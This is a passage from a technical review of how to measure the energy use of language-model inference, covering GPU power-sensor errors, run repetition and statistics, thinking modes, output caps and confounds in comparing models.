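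The processor's RAPL counters can also be too slow, because they update only about a thousand times a second. In *Babbling Suppression* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026), software on the processor repeatedly tested a model's unfinished code and stopped the model once the code worked. Work switched between the GPU and the processor, and each step often took less than a millisecond, which is too short for RAPL to measure. The researchers measured time instead and estimated that the tests took 2–10% of the total.

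Some studies then subtract the power the GPU draws when idle. *Green AI* subtracted 46.82 W on its A100, while *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* subtracted 76.7 W on another A100. Subtracting idle power favours slow models, because more energy comes off a longer run. After subtraction, Gemma3n:e4b used 38.4 Wh in 993 seconds on the Python problems in *Green AI*, and Llama3:8b used 38.9 Wh in 613 seconds. Adding the idle power back gives 51.3 Wh for Gemma and 46.9 Wh for Llama, which reverses their order. The subtracted figure is useful if the GPU would be switched on anyway, and the full figure is useful if it runs only to serve the model.

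### Dividing energy between the prompt and the answer

A phase of an answer can be shorter than the time between sensor readings, which makes it hard to say how much energy that phase used. Solovyeva and Castor's earlier study of prefill and decode took ten readings a second. In *Babbling Suppression*, their models took about 31 to 36 milliseconds per token on the same type of GPU, so ten readings a second is roughly one for every three tokens.

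Solovyeva and Castor's finding that prefill uses most of the energy when prompts are long is much more secure than the exact share they report for short prompts. For short programming prompts, they attributed 0.7% of CodeLlama-7B's 1,082 J to prefill, or about 8 J. At the roughly 149 W that this model drew in their later tests, 8 J corresponds to about 50 milliseconds, half the time between two sensor readings. For long prompts, prefill took 84% of 258 J, which corresponds to about 1.5 seconds, or some fifteen readings.

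Most drivers for the A10 return power averaged over one second. If theirs did, the readings during a ten-token answer still included power from prefill. This probably caused little error, because the three models they examined in detail drew similar power, between 141 and 149 W. When power is nearly constant, the division of energy depends mostly on time, which software can measure precisely.

*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution* proposes using only the readings taken after the sensor has caught up with the change in power at the start of a phase and before the phase ends. When the sensor reports a one-second average, a phase shorter than a second has no such readings, so the method can't be used.

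Vellaisamy and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring whole runs of different lengths. They made the model generate an exact number of tokens, $N$, and described the energy of a run as

$$E(N) = E_{\text{fixed}} + N \times E_{\text{step}}$$

A run's energy has a fixed part, which covers prefill and set-up, and a part that grows by roughly the same amount with each further step. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B ran on an H200 with 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Generating 10 tokens per request took 1.19 kJ, and generating 512 took 5.93 kJ. The 502 extra steps therefore took 4.74 kJ, or about 9.4 J each. Each step produces one token per request, so each token used about 0.6 J. The fixed part was about 1.1 kJ, which is 92% of the short run's energy and 18% of the long run's.

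This method needs no readings inside a phase, and any constant error that affects both runs cancels out. It assumes that every step uses the same energy, but later tokens use somewhat more, so the formula holds only for the range of lengths that the tester measured.

### How to reduce the timing errors

Yang and colleagues recommend repeating a program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, so that the run is much longer than the averaging window. Van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) object in *PowerSensor3* that long repetitions use time and energy and may not resemble how a program normally runs. This is less of a problem for language models, because a test can send many different questions one after another, as happens in a busy service.

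The next step is to discard the readings from the start, while the reported power is still rising. With a one-second average on the RTX 3090, Yang and colleagues dropped the first 1.25 seconds. The card took 0.25 seconds to reach full power, and the average took another second to catch up. With the 100-millisecond option, they dropped the first 0.25 seconds and shifted the remaining readings 100 milliseconds earlier to match them to the work during which the power was drawn.

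For the A100, the tester also has to shift the program's timing relative to the sensor's cycle. Yang and colleagues ran a program 64 times and paused for 25 milliseconds after every 8 or 16 repetitions. Each pause shifted the program by one averaging window, so the readings gradually covered the whole program. The pauses reduced the standard deviation of the error from as much as 30% to below 5%. Yang and colleagues also recommend running four separate trials with a random delay between them.

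They tested the whole procedure on nine ordinary programs, including image recognition and the language model BERT. When they ran each program once and accepted nvidia-smi's figures, the error against the external meter averaged 39% and reached about 70% in some cases. The procedure reduced the average to 4.9%.

A study should record the driver version, query option and polling interval so that readers can work out which stretch of time each power reading covered. Of seven earlier studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, five mentioned nvidia-smi or NVML without explaining how they used it.

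### The error that repetition cannot remove

The remaining 5% or so comes from calibration. NVIDIA documents an accuracy of ±5 W. Yang and colleagues compared the sensor with their external meter at seven power levels on an RTX 3090. Plotted against the meter's readings, the sensor's readings formed an almost perfectly straight line, but its slope was not quite one, so the error grew with power. On most of the cards they could test this way, the error was within ±5% of the reading. At 700 W, the maximum for an H100, 5% is 35 W. They attribute the error to small differences between the resistors, and found no pattern by model or manufacturer, so a tester can't look up a correction for a particular card.

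The external meter's rated accuracy for current is ±0.5 A, which is 4% at 150 W, and the meter omits up to 10 W that the card can draw through a separate supply line. Because the same meter measured every card, the differences between cards are better established than the exact error of any one card.

A proportional error does not affect relative comparisons on a single GPU. If a card reads 5% low, models that use 3,000 J and 2,400 J appear to use 2,850 J and 2,280 J, so the first still appears to use 1.25 times as much as the second. For this reason, Yang and colleagues consider the sensor reliable for making programs more efficient on one card.

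Comparisons between two GPUs are less safe. If one card reads 5% low and another 5% high, a model that uses 3,000 J on both appears to use 2,850 J on the first and 3,150 J on the second, a difference of 10.5%. This can happen with two cards of the same type, since the scheduler on a shared cluster may assign one model to one A100 and the next model to another. Repeating each test on the same card would only make the false difference look more certain.

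The safest solution is to run every model on the same physical card and record its serial number. To compare types of GPU, the tester can measure several cards of each type or check each card against an external meter. PowerSensor3, an open design by van der Vlugt and colleagues, takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than €100 in components, but someone has to open the computer to install it. Without such a check, a difference of less than about 10% between two cards may come entirely from their sensors. Al Mamun and Uddin found a more than twofold gap between their A100 and L40S machines, which is far too large to be the result of calibration error.

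## Keeping the machine steady and repeating the run

A model that answers the same questions twice on the same GPU rarely uses exactly the same energy, even if the sensor is perfect. The card may be warmer the second time, or another program may be competing for the processor. Some of these disturbances are random, and repeated runs average them out. Others favour one model every time, for example when a card warms up over an afternoon and the tester always runs model A before model B.

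### How a disturbance changes the result

Energy is power multiplied by time, so a disturbance has to change one or the other. For small changes, the percentages roughly add:

$$\frac{\Delta E}{E} \approx \frac{\Delta P}{P} + \frac{\Delta t}{t}$$

Suppose a GPU draws 300 W for ten seconds, using 3,000 J. If another program keeps the processor busy and the GPU waits an extra second at 80 W for its next instructions, the run takes 10% longer but uses only 2.7% more energy. If instead the GPU gets hot and lowers its clock speed, so that the same work takes eleven seconds at 290 W, it uses 3,190 J, or 6.3% more. A tester can't tell these cases apart from total energy alone, but usually can by also logging power, running time, temperature and clock speed.

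| Disturbance | Effect on power | Effect on time | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background programs | Raise processor power | Longer, as the GPU waits | Dips in GPU power |
| Other users on the GPU | Raise it, since the sensor reads the whole card | Longer, as users share the chip | A second process on the GPU |
| Cold start | Varies while the model loads | Longer first run | First run differs from the rest |
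| Heat | Slightly higher, or lower if the GPU slows down | Longer if the GPU slows down | Energy drifts as temperature rises |
| Power limit | Cannot exceed the limit | Longer for demanding work | Power stays flat at the limit |
| Start-up and drain | Somewhat lower | Fewer tokens per second | Few requests running at once |
| Prompts left in a cache | Little change | Shorter prefill | Later runs of the same prompts are faster |

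### Other programs and other users

The simplest protection is a machine that nobody else uses. Rubei, Moussaid and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt engineering and its implications on the energy consumption*, tested Llama 3 on an isolated desktop computer. Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, rated 22 coding models by energy and accuracy. They let no other programs run and downloaded the models before testing.

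Solovyeva and Castor worked on a cluster open to all employees of their university. Before every answer, they checked the GPU and went ahead only if theirs was the only active process. Someone could still have started a job in the middle of an answer, but the next check would have caught it. Their longest answers averaged 11,338 J, which at roughly 149 W is about 76 seconds, so another job could have affected little more than a minute of data. A single check at the start of each trial could have missed much more, because some trials lasted nearly three hours.

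Al Mamun and Uddin write that they controlled the conditions, but they don't describe any check of this kind.

### Cold starts, heat and power limits

Before a model can answer, the computer has to copy its parameters from disk to the GPU's memory, and the first requests often trigger further set-up. Whether the energy used for these steps belongs in the total depends on the research question. If loading takes 6,000 J and each answer takes 600 J, loading doubles the energy per answer in a test of ten questions but adds only 1% in a test of a thousand. Rubei and colleagues left loading out, as did Zine and colleagues. Mehditabar and colleagues recorded loading and answering separately, so readers can choose whether to include loading.

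A warm-up run addresses the remaining cold-start effects. Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Batching for Green AI*, noticed in early tests of image classifiers that their GTX 1080 idled at higher power for the first few minutes. This shifted the average energy of some set-ups, so they passed 256 batches of 32 images through each model before measuring. Zine and colleagues warmed up each language model with three short prompts and one prompt long enough to fill its context window.

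A warm-up helps less if it heats the wrong component. In *Green Prompt Engineering*, De Martino, Zadenoori and colleagues (2025) had the processor calculate Fibonacci numbers for five minutes before their tests. This warms the processor but leaves the graphics card cold, and the card does most of the computation when a language model runs.

A hot chip leaks more current, so it draws more power for the same work. Above a certain temperature, the GPU also lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. It also slows down when a demanding model reaches the power limit, a setting that caps how much power the card may draw.

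An administrator can lower a GPU's power limit, and users of a shared machine may not know. Yang and Armour kept every card at its default, which was 575 W for the RTX 5090 and 600 W for the RTX PRO 6000. A lower limit would probably not affect all models equally, because a slower clock lengthens prefill more than decode, which memory speed often limits. A tester should record the power limit along with the temperature and clock speed.

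### Pauses, caches and the order of the runs

A GPU takes time to return to idle power, so Rubei and colleagues paused for ten seconds between tests, and De Martino and colleagues paused for a minute. Ten seconds may be too short on some cards, since the TITAN V that Arafa and colleagues tested took about 20 seconds to settle. A tester can watch the power after one run and wait until it is flat, instead of copying a pause from another study.

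Pauses cool the card and warm-ups heat it, so a study that uses both needs to apply them the same way before every run. The card can start cool or warm, as long as it starts every run in the same state. A warm start is closer to what happens on a busy server.

Repeating a run can itself distort the measurement. Serving software may keep the processed beginnings of earlier prompts in a prefix cache, so if a tester sends the same questions again, the model can skip part of prefill and the second run looks more efficient than the first. Yang and Armour, and Zine and colleagues, cleared this cache between benchmark runs.

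The order of the runs is easy to get wrong. Suppose a tester runs model A thirty times in the morning and model B thirty times in the afternoon, when a warmer room raises energy use by 4%. If the models are equally efficient, model B will appear to use 4% more energy, and the difference will probably be statistically significant. Zine and colleagues avoided this by choosing each combination of settings at random, which spread its thirty repetitions over different days and servers. This was slow, because each of their 9,000 runs began by reloading the model. A faster design is to run every model once in random order, then repeat with a new order each time. Slow changes then affect all the models about equally.

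### The beginning and end of a busy run

Tests of busy servers also include periods when the server isn't busy. At the start, the server has not yet filled the GPU with requests. At the end, no more requests are waiting, and the last long answers run almost alone.

Yang and Armour measured the energy use of a nearly empty machine by running seven set-ups on a server with eight H100 GPUs and sending one request at a time. Compared with the busy server, tokens per second fell by a factor of 11, but power fell by a factor of only 1.5. Each token used 6.6 times as much energy on average.

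Energy use per token tends to rise near the end of a run, when most answers have finished and the server is generating only the few that remain. Suppose a server generates 1,000 tokens per second at 500 W for 85 seconds, then 300 tokens per second at 400 W for the last 15. The first 85 seconds use 0.50 J per token, but the whole run averages 0.54 J, which is 8% higher. The increase would be larger for a model that writes a few very long answers, because the server would stay on for longer after the other answers had finished.

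This is why Yang and Armour discarded the first 10% and last 15% of each run. They used the server's token count to identify when the run took place, which also excluded the time spent starting the benchmark software and scoring the answers. A fixed percentage may still be too small for a model whose final answers take up a third of the run. Plotting the number of requests in progress and cutting where it starts to fall would be more precise.

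Excluding the start and end of a run gives the right energy figure for an operator whose server is always full. A developer who sends 164 problems to a server and then stops should include the end in the total, because that job also uses the energy of the less efficient final stretch.

### When running time can stand in for energy

When power is nearly constant, energy varies in proportion to running time, so a run that takes 5% longer uses about 5% more energy. Al Mamun and Uddin's data come close to this pattern. Their correlations of 0.87 and 0.91 between running time and energy mean that running time accounts for about 76% and 82% of the variation in energy across their two machines together. The fit is probably closer on either machine alone, since the first machine's GPU is rated at 250 W and the second's at 350 W.

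Rubei and colleagues' results show how well time can work on a single card. They changed the prompts by marking the code to complete with tags and explaining the tags to the model. With one worked example in the prompt, the average time fell from 1.54 to 0.74 seconds, or 52%, and energy fell from 0.0000347 to 0.0000174 kWh, or 50%. With five examples, time fell by 48% and energy by 45%. (The paper gives the energy savings as 99% and 83%, which do not match its own kilowatt-hour figures.)

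Run time is a much less reliable guide to energy use when the GPU's power changes between runs. In Yarally and colleagues' tests, a GTX 1080 running a Vision Transformer peaked at 76 W when it classified one or two images at a time and at 186 W when it classified 128. Comparing the energy use of different batch sizes therefore requires measuring power.

Faster serving software can use more energy, so ranking software by response time can give the wrong energy ranking. Zine and colleagues ran Llama-3B on real ChatGPT conversations with two versions of the attention code. FlashInfer used 12% less energy than FlashAttention-3 (57.9 kJ versus 66.0 kJ), although its average response took 3% longer.

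Yang and Armour found a larger gap when they ran two models that did not fit in the GPU's memory, so the computer had to keep fetching parameters from the CPU's memory. The runs took 7 to 19 times as long as they expected for similar models held entirely in the GPU's memory. Energy per token rose by a factor of only 1.8 to 7.2, because the GPU drew less power while it waited.

A tester can work out in advance when time is safe to use. The energy ratio between two models is their power ratio times their time ratio:

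$$\frac{E_B}{E_A} = \frac{P_B}{P_A} \times \frac{t_B}{t_A}$$

On the Jetson board that Duan and colleagues tested, power ranged from 53 to 66 W, so no model drew more than 1.25 times as much as another. A model that took more than 25% longer than another must therefore have used more energy. When the difference in time is smaller, power readings are needed to tell which model used more. Time is also a better proxy for the energy use of the whole server than for that of the GPU alone. If two models draw 200 and 300 W on the GPU and the rest of the server draws a steady 600 W, the totals are 800 and 900 W, and the power ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.125.

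### How many runs are enough

Once the machine is steady, some random variation remains. The coefficient of variation (CV) describes its size and determines how many runs a study needs.

If a tester runs two models *n* times each, the difference between their average energies has a standard error of CV × √(2/*n*), as a percentage of the average. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in a statistical test at the 5% level. For that, the real difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin for an 80% chance of crossing it. Solving for *n* gives

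$$n \approx 2 \left( \frac{2.8 \times \text{CV}}{\text{difference}} \right)^2$$

Zine and colleagues measured a coefficient of variation (CV) of 4.3% over thirty repetitions, so detecting a 5% difference on a machine like theirs takes about 12 runs of each model. Yang and Armour found a typical variation of 7% between repeated runs of the same benchmark, and with a CV of that size the same comparison takes about 31 runs of each model. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

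Few studies run that many. Mehditabar and colleagues ran each combination of model and benchmark three times, Rubei and colleagues repeated each test five times, and De Martino and colleagues repeated each combination of model and prompt ten times. Solovyeva and Castor ran each trial once. Turned around, the formula gives the smallest difference that each number of runs can reliably detect:

| Runs per model | CV of 4.3% | CV of 7% |
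|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 5.1% |

The formula gives too low a threshold when there are very few runs, because the tester also has to estimate the noise from the same runs. With three runs and a CV of 4.3%, the real threshold is about 13% rather than 9.8%. A single run gives no estimate of the noise, so the first row applies only if the tester knows the CV from earlier tests on the same machine.

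Many published differences are far above these thresholds. Al Mamun and Uddin describe no repeat runs, but noise can't explain why self-consistency used almost five times as much energy as chain-of-thought. Their smaller gaps are less certain, such as the 8% difference between direct prompting (0.338 Wh per problem) and chain-of-thought (0.366 Wh). Each energy figure is an average over eight models and more than 300 problems, which removes much of the random noise. Averaging would not remove a slow drift if the researchers ran one strategy after the other.

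Comparing many models requires more runs. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and at the 5% level a tester would expect two or three false differences even if all the models used the same energy. Zine and colleagues and De Martino and colleagues both used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes more comparisons. Under the simplest and strictest correction, which divides the 5% by 55, detecting a 5% difference at a CV of 4.3% takes about 26 runs instead of 12.

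These precautions take time and electricity. De Martino and colleagues' 800 runs lasted just over seven days, and Zine and colleagues' experiment used about 400 kWh. Researchers can reduce both by running one model five or ten times, calculating the coefficient of variation, and then using most of the remaining runs on the models whose energy figures are close together.

### Repeated runs and independent evidence

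The formula assumes independent runs, but thirty consecutive runs on one card are not independent evidence about that type of GPU, because they share a chip, a sensor and a room, and often take place on the same day.

Results from a single session can look more stable than they are. In Solovyeva and Castor's test, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B always filled the 300-token limit, so it did almost the same amount of work on every problem. Its energy per answer had a standard deviation of 13 J, or 0.8% of the average. Zine and colleagues' 4.3% is about five times as large, but their runs were spread over different days and four servers, and the models' answers could also vary in length from run to run. The 0.8% describes how steady one card was during one trial, and putting it into the formula would suggest that a single run is enough to detect a 5% difference.

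Cards of the same type also differ. Manufacturing varies slightly, so one chip may need a little more voltage than another to reach the same speed, and may run hotter or slower under the same power limit. Sensor errors of up to about 5% add to this. Zine and colleagues used four identical servers with four A100 GPUs each, and reported a single CV of 4.3% for the whole cluster. Because they randomized the order of the runs, the 4.3% includes any differences between servers, so those differences probably had a standard deviation no larger than that. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the 4.3% came from the hardware.

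Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the energy readings of nominally identical cards have a standard deviation of 3%, and repeated runs on one card have a standard deviation of 4%. With $k$ cards and $n$ runs on each, the error in the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{k} + \frac{4^2}{k \times n}}\ \%$$

Thirty runs on one card leave an error of 3.1%, almost all of it from variation between cards, so even a thousand runs on that card would leave an error of 3%. Splitting the thirty runs evenly across three cards reduces the error to 1.9%.

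This matters little for comparing models on one card, but it does matter when a study reports the energy use of "an A100".

The same problem applies to the prompts a study uses. De Martino and colleagues tested whether prompts that are harder to read make models use more energy. They wrote two prompts at each of eight reading levels and ran each one ten times on five models, which gave 100 runs per level. After they allowed for prompt length, some levels differed from the simplest by about 5 kJ, or roughly 2% of the energy of a run. The repetitions establish the energy use of those prompts fairly well. But any claim about college-level prompts in general depends on two examples, and something else about their wording could explain the difference. More prompts at each level would have given better evidence than more repetitions.

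### Testing whether a ranking survives the noise

Readers usually want to know which models come out best, and a researcher can test how stable that ranking is without running the models again. The researcher repeatedly adds plausible random errors to the results, ranks the models again, and counts how often the order changes.

Mehditabar and colleagues gave each model a rating from 1 to 5 that combined energy and accuracy. They then ran twenty trials, each time shifting the underlying figures at random by up to 5% in either direction and recalculating the ratings. No model's rating changed by more than one class. In the least stable combination of task and rating method, the average change was 0.111 classes, so about one rating in nine changed.

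Errors spread evenly between −5% and +5% have a standard deviation of 2.9%. That is a reasonable allowance for the average of three runs, which would have an error of about 2.5% if the machine was as noisy as Zine and colleagues'. But the ratings are stable partly because the scale has only five broad classes, which hide small differences in energy. Two models with the same rating can also differ widely in energy use.

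Yang and Armour ran a more demanding test on their list of 21 efficient configurations. In each of 2,000 draws, they resampled the benchmark questions and attempts, which typically shifted a model's overall score by about 0.8 points, and changed the energy for each benchmark by 7%.

Eighteen configurations stayed on the list in at least 85% of the draws, and three near-ties stayed less often. Qwen3.5-4B without written reasoning stayed in only 77%, because its score was within 0.1 points of a rival's. Mistral-Medium-3.5 and GLM-4.5-Air, also without reasoning, stayed in 65% and 49%, because their energy use was within 2% of their neighbours'. No configuration outside the original list joined it in more than 40% of the draws.

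Each configuration's overall energy is an average over seven benchmarks, so if the 7% shifts are independent, they partly cancel and the average moves by only about 2.6%. That could reorder configurations 2% apart, but most of the efficient configurations were further apart than that. The test also treats every error as random. If one of the reference machines had a sensor that read low, or if a model's answers had unusually long endings, all 2,000 draws would contain the same mistake.

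Yang and Armour also removed the seven benchmarks one at a time, and only 16 of the 21 configurations stayed on the list. The choice of tasks therefore affected the list at least as much as noise between runs did.

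## Choosing the models and the settings they run with

Two of the studies above tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the same 164 Python problems and got opposite results. In Al Mamun and Uddin's tests, Qwen3:1.7B averaged 2,690 tokens per problem and caused the second-highest emissions of any model on these problems. In Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen3:4B solved 84.75% of the problems, more than any other model, and no model that used less energy solved nearly as many. The energy figures for Qwen3:4B imply answers of only about 86 tokens.

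The likely explanation is thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Al Mamun and Uddin attribute the 2,690 tokens to thinking, while an 86-token answer leaves almost no room for it. (They also count the tokens of the prompt, which can explain only part of the gap.)

An energy benchmark measures a serving configuration, which is a model together with its thinking mode, limit on answer length, numerical precision and serving software. A claim such as "Qwen3 is efficient" is incomplete without these settings.

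Prompt length can also change which model uses less energy. In *Green AI*, DeepSeek-Coder:1.3B used less energy per generated token than Qwen2.5-Coder:1.5B when prompts held about 2,000 tokens (0.84 J against 1.11 J), but more when they held 16,000 (1.69 J against 1.55 J).

Testers also have to set how randomly a model picks its next token. Alizadeh and colleagues noticed in early tests that such settings can change energy use, so they gave every model the same values, which removes one difference between models. Yang and Armour mostly used the values each developer recommends, which is how people are likely to run each model. Either choice is defensible if the study reports it.

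### What thinking adds to the bill

The cleanest way to measure how much energy thinking adds is to run one model twice on the same hardware and problems, once with thinking off and once with it on. Yang and Armour did this for 44 pairs. Thinking multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points, though the score fell in eight pairs.

The gain in score depended heavily on the model family. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while 8 of the 14 Qwen pairs lost score. The 44 pairs are also not fully independent, because Yang and Armour count the same model at two precisions as two pairs. The 14 Qwen pairs, for example, come from only nine models.

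Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, ran five such pairs on a consumer graphics card. Their fifteen prompts ranged from a question about the capital of France to a request for a Python function with tests. Energy per prompt rose by a factor of 1.7 for Gemma 4 E2B and 7.0 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the geometric mean of the five ratios is 3.4. Luo and colleagues found smaller increases for their 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly because it wrote 5,991 tokens per AIME problem even with thinking off.

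Some reported differences are much larger. Fortune (2025) reported that, in the AI Energy Score project, reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as models that couldn't reason or had reasoning switched off. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 23 times as much energy on hard problems with thinking as in chat without it.

| Comparison | What differs | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
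| Luo and colleagues, MATH-500 | Thinking | 1.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, AIME | Thinking | 1.8 |
| Zähl and colleagues, five models | Thinking | 1.7 to 7.0 |
| Yang and Armour, 44 pairs | Thinking | 3.7 on average |
| Chung and colleagues, one model | Thinking and the task | 23 |
| AI Energy Score, groups of models | Thinking and, in part, the models | 30 |

The last two rows may describe real workloads well, since people tend to use thinking for harder problems. But they are poor estimates of the effect of switching thinking on and changing nothing else.

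The studies also seem to disagree about whether thinking increases the energy used per token. Energy per token changed by less than 0.4% in Luo and colleagues' tests and by 1 to 9% in Zähl and colleagues' tests. But Yang and Armour extended the answers of four thinking configurations to as many as 128,000 tokens and found that the last tokens used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first.

The load on the machine probably explains the difference. Zähl and colleagues sent one prompt at a time. Luo and colleagues' processors drew about 340 W and used 7 J per token, which implies a little under 50 tokens per second, so their server was probably handling very few requests as well. Yang and Armour kept their server full. As the answers filled the GPU's memory, the number of simultaneous requests fell to 19 to 37% of its initial level, but power stayed at 78 to 94%, so each token used more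 energy.

Chung and colleagues' data suggest that the shrinking batch is only part of the cause. Long answers still used 1.5 times as much energy per token as chat when both ran with 128 requests at once. A joules-per-token figure from short answers is therefore a reasonable guide to the energy use of thinking on a lightly loaded desktop, but it is unreliable for a busy server.

### Output caps and truncated answers

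An output cap is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate per answer. A cap that suits direct answers can cut off a thinking model before it reaches its conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, warns that an attempt cut off this way scores zero even though the model had no chance to answer.

A tight cap on output length can make a model use few tokens per attempt but many per correct answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B was capped at 2,048 tokens, 93.3% of attempts hit the cap and average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Answers averaged 2,018 tokens, so the model used about 6,300 tokens for each correct answer. Versions that the researchers had trained to reason more briefly kept almost all of the original accuracy at a similar length, which works out at about 3,300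 tokens per correct answer.

Raising the cap on output tokens hardly matters above a certain point. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answer wrong. In a second test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left more than 99% of the answers unchanged and lengthened answers by an average of 2.9 tokens. Energy estimates should therefore use the number of tokens a model generated, not the cap.

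Yang and Armour set caps of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and scored an answer as wrong if truncation removed the result. Turning thinking on raised the share of truncated requests from 3% to 17%. In the four Qwen configurations whose scores fell the most, between 25% and 62% of requests were truncated, so the caps account for at least some of Qwen's poor results with thinking on.

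To see how much, they calculated the score on finished answers alone. If truncated answers earn nothing and make up a fraction $r$ of the total, this is

$$\text{score on finished answers} = \frac{\text{reported score}}{1 - r}$$

A model with a score of 50 and 40% of its answers truncated would reach 83, and the four Qwen configurations would reach 78 to 88. These figures are optimistic, because hard problems tend to need longer answers and the model would probably get fewer of them right. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to generate the missing text.

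A direct test is to raise the cap and run the model again. When Yang and Armour raised it beyond 32,000 tokens for four thinking configurations, scores on the 2026 AIME problems rose by 7 to 25 points and energy rose by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved from last of the four to first. In the final doubling of the cap, each extra AIME point took 1 Wh for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh for GLM-5.3-Flash.

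No single cap is neutral between these models, because a low one favours those that reason briefly and a high one favours those that can turn extra text into correct answers. If the study is meant to inform a particular use, its cap should match that use. Otherwise the tester can run the main comparison at two caps and check whether the models rank in the same order.

*Green AI* capped output at 1,300 tokens because the longest reference solution to its problems had 1,274. That limit is sensible for models that answer directly, but a thinking model could reach it before writing any code.

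Truncation rates are most useful when reported with the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished answers. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports both figures for each model. On one test, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the token cap in 48.5% of attempts, and the pass rate for those attempts was 45 percentage points lower than for finished answers. The reported pass rate was therefore about 22 points below the rate for finished answers (0.485 × 45). On another test, the model's truncation rate fell from 95.7% to 8.1% with a cap of 24,287 tokens.

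### Counting tokens instead of joules

Counting tokens requires no power sensor, but Yang and Armour found that using the count as a measure of energy put 18 to 24% of pairs of configurations in the wrong order.

Energy is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token. Across the middle 80% of the configurations tested, token counts varied by a factor of 6 to 14 and energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10, with almost no correlation between the two. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote answers of nearly the same length, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Only 10 of the 25 configurations with the best trade-offs between score and energy also had the best trade-offs between score and token count.

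Al Mamun and Uddin's results show the same problem with prompting strategies. Chain-of-thought used 8% more energy than direct prompting but fewer tokens (707 against 878). ReAct used 22% less energy than self-consistency but more tokens (5,889 against 3,530). Ranking the six strategies by token count instead of energy reverses the order of four of the fifteen pairs (27%).

One reason is that their count includes both prompt tokens and generated tokens. *Green AI* estimated that, with long prompts, generating one token used as much energy as reading about 121 prompt tokens. A strategy that repeatedly sends its earlier steps back to the model can therefore reach a high token count while using little energy.

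Researchers without power readings can estimate energy use better if they account for the model's size as well as the number of tokens it generates. In Alizadeh and colleagues' data, energy had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the number of generated tokens, and 0.92 with that number multiplied by the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The measurements came from one A100, so the relationship could be weaker across machines or under heavier load.

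### What a category label mixes together

Studies often sort models into groups, such as general-purpose and code-specialised, and compare the groups. The difference between two groups reflects the label only if the groups are otherwise alike. These are the eleven models that Al Mamun and Uddin tested, with the labels they gave them and the year of the report they cite for each:

| Model | Purpose | Year | Reasoning | Later analyses |
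|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2:1B | General | 2024 | No | Dropped |
| Qwen3:1.7B | General | 2025 | Yes | Dropped |
| Phi4:14B | General | 2024 | Yes | Kept |
| GPT-OSS:20B | General | 2025 | Yes | Kept |
| Gemma3:27B | General | 2025 | No | Kept |
| StarCoder2:3B | Code | 2024 | No | Dropped |
| CodeGemma:7B | Code | 2024 | No | Kept |
| Qwen2.5-Coder:7B | Code | 2024 | No | Kept |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2:16B | Code | 2024 | Yes | Kept |
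| Qwen3-Coder:30B | Code | 2025 | Yes | Kept |
| CodeLlama:34B | Code | 2023 | No | Kept |

The researchers chose the models to cover size, purpose and reasoning, and argue that this separates the effect of specialisation from that of size. Three size classes, two purposes and two kinds of reasoning give twelve possible combinations. The eleven models fill ten of them, and nine of the ten contain a single model. If the only small general-purpose model with reasoning does badly, the study can't show whether the cause is that combination or something particular to that model.

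The groups also differ in reasoning and age. Three of the five general models have the reasoning label, compared with two of the six code models, and three general models date from 2025, compared with one code model. Age affects accuracy in particular, as scores for models without thinking rose by 22 to 29% per year in Yang and Armour's sample.

Parameter count also doesn't match the groups by size. The study puts GPT-OSS:20B in a larger size class than CodeGemma:7B, but GPT-OSS:20B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, roughly half as many as CodeGemma:7B.

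All this weakens the study's comparisons between individual models. Al Mamun and Uddin cite Qwen3:1.7B solving 77% more HumanEval+ problems than CodeGemma:7B as evidence against an advantage for specialised models. But Qwen3:1.7B ran with thinking enabled and is a year newer. The comparison shows that a small general model can beat a larger code model, but not how well either would have done with the other's training.

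### Why matched pairs are better evidence

A matched pair differs in only one respect, so any consistent difference in energy use must come from that or from measurement error. Thinking is easy to test this way because many models let the tester turn it on or off. Specialisation is harder to test because it requires a general model and a code version built from it.

*Green AI* happens to include one such pair, Gemma:7B and CodeGemma:7B. It also has a looser one, DeepSeek-LLM:7B and DeepSeek-Coder:6.7B, which share a developer and are nearly the same size. Their results on the Python completion tasks were:

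| Model | J per token | Total energy (Wh) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma:7B | 3.55 | 125.7 | 43.9% |
| CodeGemma:7B | 3.51 | 66.3 | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-LLM:7B | 2.76 | 51.3 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder:6.7B | 2.77 | 87.3 | 66.1% |

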